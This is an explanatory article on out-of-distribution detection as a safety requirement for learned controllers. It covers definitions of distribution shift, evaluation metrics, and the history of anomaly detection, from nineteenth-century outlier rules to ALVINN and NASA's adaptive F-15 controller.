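# Out-of-distribution detection as a safety requirement for learned controllers

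## What does it mean for an input to lie outside a controller's training distribution?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising, while a machine-learning system is running, that an input differs from the system's training data. Safety engineers care about it mainly for learned controllers, which are control systems in which a trained model chooses the actions or supplies the perception they depend on. Examples include a neural network that steers a car and one that finds the runway for a landing aircraft. Developers test such a controller on data much like its training data, so a good score is weak evidence of how it will perform on other inputs. Engineers and regulators therefore increasingly expect the system to detect unfamiliar inputs and hand over control to something safer. "Unfamiliar" is hard to define, and research groups have defined it in different ways.

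### The braking loop

Automatic braking is a simple example. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes a simulated system in which a camera photographs the road and a neural network, called the perception model, estimates the distance to the car ahead. A second model, trained by trial and error to earn a reward, uses that distance and the car's own speed to set the braking force. The car slows, the camera takes its next picture from further along the road, and the cycle repeats. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (2020), runs of a similar system begin at 90 to 100 km/h, roughly 100 m from the obstacle, and the reward favours stopping between 1 and 3 m short of it.

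A controller's actions affect its later inputs, whereas a photo-sorting program's mistakes don't change the next picture it receives. If a braking system overestimates the distance to an obstacle, it brakes too gently, so the car gets closer at a higher speed than it did in training, and the next image may be even less like the training data. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) describes the same effect for a delivery drone. If engineers collect data while the drone flies cautiously and it later flies aggressively, its flight paths differ from those in the data, and its learned models of how others behave become dangerously inaccurate. The paper also points out that inputs within one journey resemble each other. Developers shuffle together images from many trips and many kinds of weather, but a car on a single trip will probably meet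 only one kind, so an error caused by the weather can last for the whole drive.

### From a training set to a training distribution

The training set is a finite list of pairs, each containing an input x, here a camera image, and the correct output y, here the true distance. Statisticians treat these pairs as independent draws from a probability distribution with density p(x, y), called the training distribution. Nobody observes this distribution directly; developers have only the sample. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training distribution would not plausibly have produced it.

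In a simulator, the boundary of the training distribution can be defined exactly. Cai and Koutsoukos trained their perception model on images with a precipitation setting between 0 and 20 and counted anything above 20 as OOD. Of their 200 test episodes, 108 stayed within that range and 92 went above it. But an image at 21 presumably looks much like one at 19, and real roads have no precipitation setting that could define the boundary.

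Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work and proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detectors. A distribution Q is OOD relative to a training distribution P if, for every δ between 0 and 1, some region holds more than a share δ of Q's probability and less than any positive share of P's. That second share must be zero, so in effect the two distributions cannot overlap. Photographs of cars meet this condition relative to a dataset of animals. Images from a week of driving in both drizzle and storms do not, because the drizzle images could have come from the training distribution.

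The definition also concerns whole distributions, while a braking system has to judge one image at a time. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an outlier may come from a thinly populated part of the training distribution, so it doesn't always mean the distribution has changed. The distribution can also change without producing outliers. For example, if the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the new data have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, every new value falls where the training density is highest. Similarly, a car stuck behind the same lorry for an hour may record images that are each typical of the training data but vary much less.

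For high-dimensional inputs, the convex hull of the training examples (the smallest convex shape that contains them all) is a poor test of whether an input is familiar. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues from theory and experiment that with more than about 100 dimensions a new point almost surely falls outside the hull, and a camera image has many thousands. By this criterion, practically every test image would be OOD, including those the model handles well. This does not mean that all new images are equally risky.

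### Kinds of shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y). The usual names for a shift record which factor has moved:

- In a covariate shift p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. Developers train on daytime images and the car drives at night; a given image still corresponds to the same distance.
- In a label shift p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. A pedestrian detector goes into service in a country with more pedestrians, who look the same as those at home.
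- In a concept shift p(y|x) changes, in the purest case with p(x) as before. Take y to be the right braking force. Once the brakes have worn, the same image at the same speed calls for a harder press.

The first two examples come from Sinha and colleagues, and the third adapts their case of a drone with worn actuators. The type of shift affects what a detector can catch. Every single image may be familiar under a pure label shift. A pure concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged, so it can't be detected from camera images alone. Sinha and colleagues note that the common ways of estimating a model's uncertainty on OOD inputs generally apply only to covariate shift.

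Semantic shift usually refers to inputs of a kind absent from the training categories, such as a deer shown to a model that can only answer "car" or "pedestrian". Some authors classify this as label shift, since new labels change p(y). *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports that most research on OOD detection concerns semantic shift. Zhang and colleagues follow the same convention, so they count a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution if "dog" is a known label, because the model ought to classify it correctly. This is reasonable for sorting photos but awkward for a braking system, since a detector built to this convention should not flag a dirty lens. Yang and colleagues make an exception for high-risk tasks, where the model should decline any input that deviates from its training data, and emergency braking probably qualifies.

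### Three regions that people confuse

The operational design domain (ODD) is a written specification of the conditions under which engineers design a system or component to work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian-braking demonstrator that runs only in a simulator. Its ODD is deliberately small: single-lane rural asphalt roads, clear daytime weather, at most 70 km/h, no other traffic, and no more than one pedestrian, moving in a straight line at under 15 km/h.

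The in-distribution region is the set of inputs that the training distribution could plausibly have produced. It depends on the data the developers collected, not on the specification.

The model scope is the set of inputs on which a model is right. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the set of all x for which f(x) = Ω(x), where f is the model and Ω gives the true answer. For a distance estimate, "right" would mean accurate within some tolerance. Two networks trained on the same data share an in-distribution region but will probably differ in scope. Nobody can determine the scope exactly, because that would require the right answer for every possible input.

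Traffic signs show how the regions differ. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the model may never learn the sign from only a handful of training images. A model can also fail to learn a sign because developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. The table adds a few cases from the braking example.

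| Input | In the ODD? | In-distribution? | In the model scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in clear daylight, correctly found | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equally ordinary scene, pedestrian overlooked | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rare domestic sign, misread | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Scene brighter than any training image, read correctly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chinese sign, car for the European market | No | No | Probably not |
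| Training image from outside the stated conditions | No | Yes | Either |

Researchers disagree about whether the rare sign is out-of-distribution (OOD). Its few images came from the training distribution, so a statistician could call it unusual but in-distribution. Hodge and colleagues place it outside the region the model covers, and they also count gaps in the model's learning as OOD with respect to the model. Guérin and colleagues would call such a gap an in-distribution error, which a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not be expected to catch.

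Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, in steps. One network's accuracy fell from about 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. The images become OOD at some point in this series, but the data don't determine where. At the 80% step, a strict detector that rejected every image would discard four correct answers for every wrong one.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) give a simpler picture in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, placing both the in-distribution region and the model scope inside the ODD. They describe this as a choice based on safety authorities' advice to collect training data that represent the ODD. In their runway-detection experiment, only about 64% of the original training images lay inside the ODD, so the team removed the rest to make the data fit this picture.

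A component and the machine learning model inside it can also have different ODDs. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, give the example of a take-off component that must work at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Data from below sea level are too scarce for training, so the model's ODD starts at sea level. A take-off from an airfield below sea level is then inside the component's ODD but outside the model's. They reserve the word "novelty" for an input that falls within the written ODD only because the ODD omits a relevant parameter. For example, an ODD that lists weather and speed but not the height of the sun would include a driver's view directly into a sunset.

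### One term, several meanings

"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) has a narrow and a broad sense, so readers have to check which one each author uses. In the narrow sense, an OOD input belongs to a new class. The broad sense, which Yang and colleagues call generalized OOD detection and Hodge and colleagues adopt, also covers several neighbouring tasks. Outlier detection searches a complete dataset for its odd members. Anomaly detection compares new items with a defined idea of normal, and novelty detection looks for new kinds of thing without presuming that they are faults. Open-set recognition also requires the system to keep classifying the known kinds correctly.

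Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that the ambiguity of the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) may lead people to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when they have done so only in limited cases. The meaning of "model scope" has also begun to shift. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), an input is out of scope when the model's internal representation lacks the features on which its output is known to rely, whether or not that output is correct.

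### Alarms, misses and how to count them

A detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses (no alarm when one was needed) but increases false alarms. What counts as a miss or a false alarm depends on what the detector is meant to find. If the network still estimates the right distance from a storm image, an alarm is correct for a detector meant to find OOD inputs, but false for one meant to find the model's errors. If the network overlooks a pedestrian in an ordinary scene and the detector raises no alarm, that is correct for the first purpose but a miss for the second.

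Guérin and colleagues argue for counting the model's errors, because the aim is to prevent them and anyone with labelled test data can count them. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) agrees and adds that the training data often include items the model gets wrong. The drawback is that the result applies to only one model, so a retrained network needs a new evaluation.

Researchers compare detectors without fixing a threshold by varying it across its full range and plotting the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged. The area under this curve, called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks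 and then tested it on dogs, a well-known detector had an AUROC of only 0.537.

A car, however, runs its detector at one threshold. At ten images a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per image means 360 alarms an hour, though they would tend to cluster. Papers therefore also report FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, but they differ on which inputs count as positives. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, so their figure is the share of in-distribution inputs that trigger an alarm when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. Yang and colleagues describe the convention that treats normal inputs as the positives, which makes FPR@95 the share of abnormal inputs that the detector misses. According to *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), developers can measure a detector's false-alarm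 rate, but they can get no absolute figure for the share of unknown inputs it catches, because nobody has a representative sample of those inputs.

### Requirement, safety case, certification

A safety requirement is a property that developers must show a system has because the hazard analysis depends on it. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for a "ghost". They addressed ghost braking by requiring that the recognition component "shall reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data", which makes OOD detection itself a safety requirement.

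A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. SMIRK's safety case drew on 34 documents and other artefacts, even though the system's ODD is tiny. Hodge and colleagues stress that developers must maintain a safety case for as long as the system operates, because the environment keeps changing.

In certification, an authority, or a body acting for it, formally finds that a product meets the applicable rules. The applicant supplies the evidence, and the certifier judges it. Conventional rules were written for behaviour that engineers specified and programmed. A trained model infers its behaviour from data, so those rules only partly fit it.

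## What was anomaly detection for before there were learned controllers?

Statisticians and engineers were writing rules for flagging odd data more than a century before neural networks steered vehicles. Most of these rules measure how far a value lies from normal, then compare that distance with a threshold. People in different fields responded to alarms differently and had different reasons for setting the threshold high or low.

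### Throwing out a bad measurement

Nineteenth-century astronomers and surveyors measured the same quantity several times and took the average, which a single blunder could spoil. Anscombe (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, reports that the German astronomer Bessel refused in 1838 to reject a reading merely because it lay far from the rest, since doing so would make the results arbitrary. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce proposed the first rule based on probability in 1852. Under his rule, suspect readings are dropped if the probability of the errors in the full set is less than the probability of the remaining errors multiplied by the probability of making exactly that many abnormal readings.

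*Peirce's criterion for the elimination of suspect experimental data* (Ross, 2003) applies Peirce's rule to ten pressure readings. Eight lie between 98.1 and 103.0 kPa, and the other two are 89.0 and 90.0. The mean is 98.6 and the standard deviation is 5.02. With one suspect among ten readings, the rule allows a deviation of 9.43. The reading of 89.0 is 9.60 from the mean, so it is rejected. With two suspects the rule allows only 7.88, so the reading of 90.0, which is 8.60 from the mean, is rejected too. A simpler rule, published by the astronomer William Chauvenet in 1863, rejects a reading if the probability of a deviation that large is below 1/(2n), where n is the number of readings. On the same data it allows a deviation of 9.84 and keeps all ten readings.

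The economist and statistician Edgeworth, in *On Discordant Observations* (1887), traced such disagreements to different assumptions about what causes an odd reading. He simulated measurements by adding up ten random digits. If the only possible mistake is to add or subtract 100, a total of 136 is certainly a mistake. If mistakes can be of any size, a total of 73 is harder to judge. The odds against it are about 250 to 1, but Edgeworth had drawn 280 such totals, so one that rare was not surprising.

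The same problem affects any search for the most extreme value. Augustus De Morgan had noticed that the digit 7 is scarce among the first 608 digits of π. Edgeworth put the odds against this being chance at about 45 to 1 if the digit was chosen beforehand, but only about 5 to 1 if it was chosen because it deviated most among the ten digits. A detector that checks ten camera images a second has far more opportunities to find an extreme value by chance.

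The test now named after Frank Grubbs, a statistician at the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories, divides the largest deviation by the standard deviation of the sample:

T = (x_max − x̄) / s

Other statisticians had suggested testing an outlier by dividing its distance from the sample mean by the sample standard deviation, and Grubbs derived the exact distribution of this ratio in *Sample Criteria for Testing Outlying Observations* (1950). *Procedures for Detecting Outlying Observations in Samples* (Grubbs, 1974) applies the test to ten copper wires. Nine broke at between 568 and 584 pounds and the tenth at 596. The ratio is T = (596 − 575.2)/8.70 = 2.39, and a value that high would occur only a little more than 1% of the time if all ten wires came from one normal population. Grubbs advised investigating the wire. If the experimenter already knows that something went wrong, the reading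 should be discarded without any test, even if it agrees with the others.

In 1980 the statistician Douglas Hawkins defined an outlier as an observation so far from the others that one suspects it was "generated by a different mechanism". His definition is close to the modern idea of an out-of-distribution (OOD) input.

These writers wanted the alarm to protect an average. Anscombe compared a rejection rule to fire insurance. The premium is the extra variance the rule adds to the estimate when every reading is good, and the protection is the variance it removes when some are bad. The comparison also suits detectors, since their false alarms do harm too. But Anscombe's analysis assumes that whatever spoils one reading does not affect its neighbours, which is untrue of a braking loop.

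### Looking for a cause in the factory

Around 1920 Western Electric, which made telephone equipment, learned that adjusting a process after every departure from its average can make the product more variable. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (2008), the company asked the physicist Walter Shewhart to work out which departures deserved action. Shewhart's answer, in 1924, was the control chart. An engineer takes a small sample at intervals, plots its average in order of time, and draws two limits:

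x̄ ± 3σ/√n

Here x̄ is the long-run average, σ the standard deviation of single items and n the sample size. When a point falls outside the limits, the engineer looks for an "assignable" cause, meaning something beyond the ordinary variation of the process, such as a worn tool. Removing the cause reduces the variation.

Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, calls a process controlled when past experience allows people to predict, within limits, how it will vary. The limits therefore depend on which past data the engineer uses. In one example, the standard deviation of 204 measurements of electrical insulation was 465, but the estimate from successive groups of four was 328. Drift in the process had inflated the first figure. For averages of four, the limits would be about 698 either side of the centre with the larger figure and 492 with the smaller. The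 chart built from groups of four signalled trouble, and engineers found and removed the causes. A detector's threshold can likewise be too wide if its reference data already contain the conditions it is supposed to flag.

Three-sigma limits give about three false signals in 1,000 with plenty of data, and perhaps five in 100 with very little. Shewhart defended them on economic grounds, saying that across many industrial processes they had roughly balanced the cost of needless searches against the cost of missed faults. But he also cites calculations by F. W. Winters showing that, with samples of four, the chart detects a difference of one standard deviation between the averages of two sources only 4% of the time.

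Shewhart later advised engineers to look at sequences too. Seven or more consecutive points on one side of the centre line suggest that the average has moved, even if every point is inside the limits. Few tests for single readings could have detected this change.

A product usually has several measurements, and checking each on its own chart ignores how they vary together. Harold Hotelling, a statistician at Columbia University, developed control charts for several variables as part of the wartime Statistical Research Group, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. In the form given by the statistical software maker PRIMER-e, the chart plots

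T² = (y − ȳ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (y − ȳ)

where y is the list of new measurements, ȳ holds their averages while the process was in control, and S is the matrix of their variances and covariances over the same period. Suppose a car has two speed sensors whose readings have a correlation of 0.9, and measure each in standard deviations from its average. If both read 2 too high, T² is about 4. If one reads 2 too high and the other 2 too low, T² is 80. Neither sensor would cross a three-sigma limit in either case, but the second pair of readings is very strange for sensors that normally agree.

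### Declining to answer

C. K. Chow worked on machines that read printed characters. Such a machine could pass a doubtful character to a human clerk, which cost money, but less than a mistake did. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957) and *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out when a classifier should hand over a decision in this way.

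A wrong answer has a loss of 1, a correct answer a loss of 0, and an abstention a loss of d. P(k|x) is the probability that input x belongs to class k.

1. If the machine answers k, it is wrong with probability 1 − P(k|x), so that is the expected cost of the answer.
2. The cheapest answer is the most probable class. If its probability is m(x), the expected cost is 1 − m(x).
3. Abstaining costs d whatever the input is.
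4. The machine should therefore abstain when d < 1 − m(x), which is the same as m(x) < 1 − d.

Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of d = 0.2, so the threshold is 0.8. A smudged character has probability 0.70 of being an 8, 0.25 of being a 3 and 0.05 of being a B. Answering "8" has an expected loss of 0.30, so the machine should abstain. If the probability of an 8 were 0.90, the expected loss would be 0.10, and the machine should answer.

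Chow's 1970 paper also shows that the abstention rate determines the error rate. If d rises from 0.10 to 0.11, the machine is wrong on between 10% and 11% of the inputs it newly accepts. An operator can add up the errors from each such increase to calculate the error rate without knowing any of the right answers. This works only if the probabilities are correct, which nobody can assume for inputs unlike the data used to estimate them.

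Even correct class probabilities don't measure how unfamiliar an input is. Suppose two equally common classes have measurements that follow normal distributions with means −2 and 2 and standard deviation 1. With d = 0.1, Chow's rule abstains when x is between about −0.55 and 0.55, where the classes overlap. At x = 12, ten standard deviations from the nearer mean, it chooses the second class with near-total confidence. Neither class would plausibly produce such a value, but the second is so much more likely to produce it than the first that it receives almost all the probability. This is the right choice if the input must belong to one of the two classes, but an input such as an ink blot belongs to neither.

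### Switching away from a failed part

Control engineers in the 1970s wanted aircraft and spacecraft to keep working after a sensor or actuator failed. Richard Beard's 1971 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems through Self-Reorganization*, proposed that a system should respond to an alarm by rearranging itself around the failed part.

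The method relies on a mathematical model of the machine. At each moment the model takes the current estimate of the machine's state and the latest command, and predicts the next measurement. The difference between the actual and predicted measurements is the residual:

r = y − ŷ

Sensor noise keeps the residual r, the difference between measured and predicted output, from being exactly zero even in a healthy machine. Engineers estimate the residual's normal covariance V and raise an alarm when rᵀV⁻¹r exceeds a threshold. This statistic has the same form as Hotelling's T², but it compares each measurement with a new prediction instead of a fixed average, so a legitimate manoeuvre need not trigger an alarm.

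For example, a car travels at 20.0 m/s and its controller commands a deceleration of 5 m/s². After 0.2 seconds the model predicts 19.0 m/s, but the sensor reads 19.4, so the residual is 0.4 m/s. If the residual's normal standard deviation is 0.1 m/s, this is four standard deviations from zero. Worn brakes would produce such a residual. Camera images alone cannot reveal this concept shift, but the residual does because it compares a command with its effect.

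The 0.4 m/s residual doesn't identify the problem, though, because a wet road, a heavy trailer or a faulty speed sensor could each produce it. Beard's filter addressed this by tuning the model's feedback so that each failure on a list moved the vector of residuals in a different direction. Alan Willsky's 1976 survey, *A Survey of Design Methods for Failure Detection in Dynamic Systems*, covers this approach and others, including statistical tests on prediction errors and voting among duplicate sensors.

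Of the older uses of anomaly detection, this one most resembles monitoring a learned controller, because the detector runs inside the control loop and an alarm can change what the machine does next. But the detector needs an accurate model of what the sensors should read. Engineers can write equations for the speed of a braking car but have no comparable equations for every pixel of a street scene.

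### Finding intruders and other rare events

Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) applied anomaly detection to computer security. Earlier security tools often depended on knowing the weakness an attacker would use. Denning hypothesized that exploiting any weakness involves abnormal use of the system, so a program could find break-ins by watching for such use.

The model uses the system's logs to build a statistical profile of each user's behaviour, with measures such as how often someone logs in or how much processor time a program uses. In its simplest statistical form, it flags any value more than d standard deviations from the mean. Denning justified this with Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance and puts at most 1/d² of the probability outside those limits. For d = 4, that upper bound is 6.25%. The actual figure for normally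 distributed data is about 0.006%, so not assuming normality makes the guarantee much weaker.

In intrusion detection, an alarm went to a security officer, who had to decide whether it meant an attack. This is difficult when attacks are rare. Suppose a system records a million events a day, of which 20 belong to an attack, and the detector catches all 20 but falsely flags 0.1% of the rest. The officer receives about 1,020 alarms, and only 2% of them are real. Even if every attack is abnormal, as Denning hypothesized, most abnormal events may be innocent, such as an employee working late.

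Around 2000, researchers in machine learning began to replace hand-built profiles with boundaries learned from data. In *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (2001), Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues set out the one-class support vector machine. It needs examples of normal data only, which suits problems where failures are rare or expensive to produce: nobody wants to wreck a hundred jet engines to collect vibration data. The method maps the examples into a space with many dimensions and looks for a flat surface that separates most of them from the origin by the widest possible margin. New items on the origin's side count as novel. (A close relative, support vector data description, encloses the examples in a sphere.)

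A setting called ν limits the share of training examples that may fall on the wrong side of the boundary. With ν = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, that is at most 100. This gives the developer some control over false alarms on data like the training set. It doesn't limit how many anomalies the method misses, because the training data contain none.

### A standard test for neural networks

A neural network that classifies images usually ends with a softmax function, which turns the network's raw score z for each class into a number between 0 and 1:

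p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The results add up to 1, so people often read them as probabilities. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel warned against this. They gave random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it assigned its chosen digit a probability of 91%.

Even so, the largest softmax value tended to be higher for inputs that the network classified correctly than for its errors or for inputs from other datasets. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore proposed it as a simple baseline for later detectors to beat. It is Chow's quantity m(x), with the network's estimate in place of the true probability. They used it to predict which answers were wrong, as Chow had intended, and also to recognise inputs from outside the training distribution, which Chow's rule was not designed to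 do. Christopher Bishop had suggested in 1994 that a network's users should check the density of the training data around each input, which is a more direct way to recognise such inputs.

The paper's procedure was at least as influential as its detector. Researchers train a network on one dataset, mix that dataset's test images with images from another, and use AUROC to measure how well the detector's score separates the two. Anyone can repeat this in an afternoon with public data, and it gives a single number for ranking methods. Zhang and colleagues' OpenOOD benchmark still follows this basic pattern. The test is limited for safety work because it counts every image from the second dataset as something to catch, whether or not that image would cause any harm.

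### The missing link to a hazard

Much of a present-day detector comes from this history. Some detectors apply Hotelling's distance to a network's internal values. Shewhart and Chow both treated setting a threshold as a trade-off between flagging too much and flagging too little, and control engineers showed how an alarm can trigger an automatic change of control while a machine is moving. Intrusion detection and one-class learning contributed the practice of describing normal data so that a system can flag problems nobody has listed.

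None of these traditions offered a way to work out what hazard an unfamiliar input could lead to, and most didn't need one. A mistake made the astronomers' averages less accurate, and in Shewhart's work it wasted money. Chow treated every error as equally bad, which is reasonable for misread characters but not for a car, where overlooking a pedestrian is far worse than overlooking a litter bin. Denning assumed that abnormal use was a sign of attack and left an officer to check. Fault detection came closest, because engineers chose the failures on their lists partly for what those failures could do to the aircraft, but an unfamiliar input is by definition not on such a list.

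Suppose a braking system's camera photographs a strangely painted billboard beside the road and then a mattress lying across the lane. Both images might receive the same unfamiliarity score, even though the billboard may have no effect on the distance estimate and the mattress could lead to a crash. An engineer couldn't tell them apart from the score alone, because it doesn't measure how likely each image is to cause a wrong estimate, how large the error would be, or whether the car could still stop in time.

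## How did unfamiliar inputs become a safety concern for learned controllers?

An unfamiliar input matters for safety if it leads a controller to a wrong action. In the early 1990s Dean Pomerleau, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether this happened in a network that steered a vehicle. He measured how unfamiliar each camera image was and how far the network's steering departed from a person's. He wanted the network to drive better and on more kinds of road. Later researchers took up the idea because they needed to show that a system was safe.

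### A network that redrew the road

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a neural network that followed roads. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes the first version, which took in images from a camera and a laser range finder and output a direction of travel. The version in Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (1992) used a 30-by-32-pixel image. The image fed into a much smaller layer of "hidden" units, and the 30 steering outputs received only the values of those units.

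Training took about three minutes. A person drove a quarter to half a mile, and the network learned to match the person's steering on several hundred images. If that stretch had one lane, the training data contained no two-lane roads.

To estimate reliability, Pomerleau added a second set of 960 outputs, one per pixel, and trained the network to reproduce its input image there, as an autoencoder does, while it learned to steer. The hidden layer is too small to hold every detail of an image, so it learns to encode features that recur in the training images, such as the position and angle of the road's edges. These few values can't describe a road with an extra lane, so the network reconstructs the image badly. The steering is also computed from these values, so it will probably be wrong too.

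The estimate is the correlation between the input image I and the redrawn image R:

ρ(I, R) = (mean of I×R − mean of I × mean of R) / (σ_I σ_R)

Here I×R multiplies the two images point by point, and σ is the standard deviation of an image's values. The reconstruction error is 1 − ρ. Suppose an image has four points, with brightness 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. If the network reconstructs them as 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the contrast is weaker but the pattern is the same, so ρ is 1 and the error is 0. If it reconstructs them as 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, ρ is 0 and the error is 1. Pomerleau preferred correlation to ordinary distance because overall brightness and contrast can vary even in familiar scenes.

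In the main test, the vehicle drove a quarter of a mile along a one-lane path that became a two-lane street. Pomerleau compared the reconstruction error with the steering error, which is the difference between the curve the network chose and the one a person chose. Both rose at a fork and again on the two-lane street, and their correlation over the whole drive was 0.92. This is good evidence that the two were linked on that road, but one drive with one large change of road type can't show how well reconstruction error predicts steering error in other conditions, such as rain or dusk.

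The system used the estimate to adjust its speed, driving faster when the reconstruction was good. A sudden rise in the error near a mapped intersection helped it work out where it was. It also ran several networks at once, each trained on a different kind of road, and steered with whichever reconstructed the current image best. In this way the vehicle drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour.

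Slowing down on an unfamiliar road presumably made the vehicle safer, but Pomerleau presented the method as an improvement in performance. His abstract begins by claiming that recognising novel inputs "would greatly enhance the capabilities of artificial neural networks".

### Trusting a network in routine use

In *Novelty Detection and Neural-Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) wrote that many industries were reluctant to use neural networks because nobody could demonstrate that a trained network would "continue to generate reliable outputs once it is in routine use". Bishop saw novel inputs as an important source of errors, and used the density of the training data around an input to judge whether to trust the network's output.

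The reason density matters lies in how networks learn. A network trained to minimise squared error is, with plenty of data, minimising

E = ∫ p(x) [f(x) − m(x)]² dx + noise

where f(x) is the network's output, m(x) is the average correct output for the input x, and p(x) is the density of the training distribution. Each error counts in proportion to p(x), so training does almost nothing to correct the output where the density is close to zero. For example, take a region that holds one millionth of the training distribution's probability. An error of 10 units throughout that region adds only 0.0001 to E, which is as much as an error of 0.01 units everywhere would add. A developer looking at the total could not tell these two cases apart.

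Low density therefore means that the training data give little support to an output, though the output may still be right. Density is also hard to estimate when an input has many dimensions. If an engineer divides each sensor's range into ten intervals, three sensors give 1,000 combinations to fill with data, and twelve give a trillion.

Bishop demonstrated the procedure by monitoring oil flow in pipelines that carry a mixture of fluids. The network took measurements but did not control anything, so an alarm meant that the operator should distrust a reading. At about the same time, Smyth was working on a related problem at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* deals with fault monitoring, where the training data may not include every kind of fault.

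### Networks that kept learning in flight

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System put neural networks into the controls of a modified F-15 fighter to help the pilot keep control after damage, such as a jammed tail surface. An early design had two kinds of network. One learned the aircraft's normal aerodynamics before the flight and then stayed fixed. The other kept learning in the air from the difference between the stored aerodynamics and estimates from current measurements. In a later design, a network learned in flight to add corrections directly to the control commands.

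NASA made it an objective of the project to develop ways of checking such networks, which it called "non-deterministic". The usual methods did not fit them well. *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, by Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, explains that DO-178B, the aviation software standard of the time, required software in service to behave as it did in testing, which a network that changes itself after take-off may not do. The paper adds that the software is deterministic, since the same inputs and starting values always give the same result, but nobody can list in advance the inputs that a damaged aircraft will produce. The starting values also vary, because a pilot may switch the learning on in mid-flight, and from a different start the network may settle on a different solution. The network also has only a few seconds to learn something useful.

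*Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumann, 2002) is a guide to checking neural networks, written for the project. It concentrates on the fixed network and leaves most of the problem of checking the learning network to further research.

One proposal was to check the network while it ran. A group at West Virginia University that included Yan Liu and Bojan Cukic designed a novelty detector for the data entering and leaving the learning network. Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues, in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, used support vector data description, which looks for the smallest sphere that contains the normal data:

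minimise R² subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² for every normal example xᵢ

where a is the centre and R the radius. A new point z is novel if ‖z − a‖² > R². The group measured these distances in a transformed space, which lets the boundary follow an irregular cloud of data. Engineers still have to choose how far outside the boundary a point may lie before it counts as an outlier.

The group fitted the boundary to 800 data points from 40 seconds of normal flight in an F-15 simulator. Each point had four sensor readings and three values for the error in the stored aerodynamics. In two further runs of about ten seconds each, they introduced a failure halfway through. In one, the left half of the tail jammed at three degrees, and in the other, the right aileron, a surface on the wing that rolls the aircraft, lost half its area. The novelty score rose sharply after each failure, and rose more for the damaged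 aileron. Two simulated failures are too few to reliably estimate how often the detector would miss a failure, or how often an unusual but harmless manoeuvre would set it off.

The group intended the detector to keep abnormal data out of the learning network. But data from a damaged aircraft are abnormal, and the network needs to learn from them, so a detector that blocked all novel data would prevent that learning. A later paper on the same controller, *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, reduces the problem by considering how novel the data are and for how long, so that the detector can ignore a brief disturbance and still report a failure.

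Liu and colleagues paired the detector with monitors of the network's learning, which measure how far its internal map is from the data it is meant to represent. The values jumped when the tail jammed, then fell almost to zero within about 50 data points, or two and a half seconds, as the network adapted. During that interval, there was little reason to trust the network's corrections.

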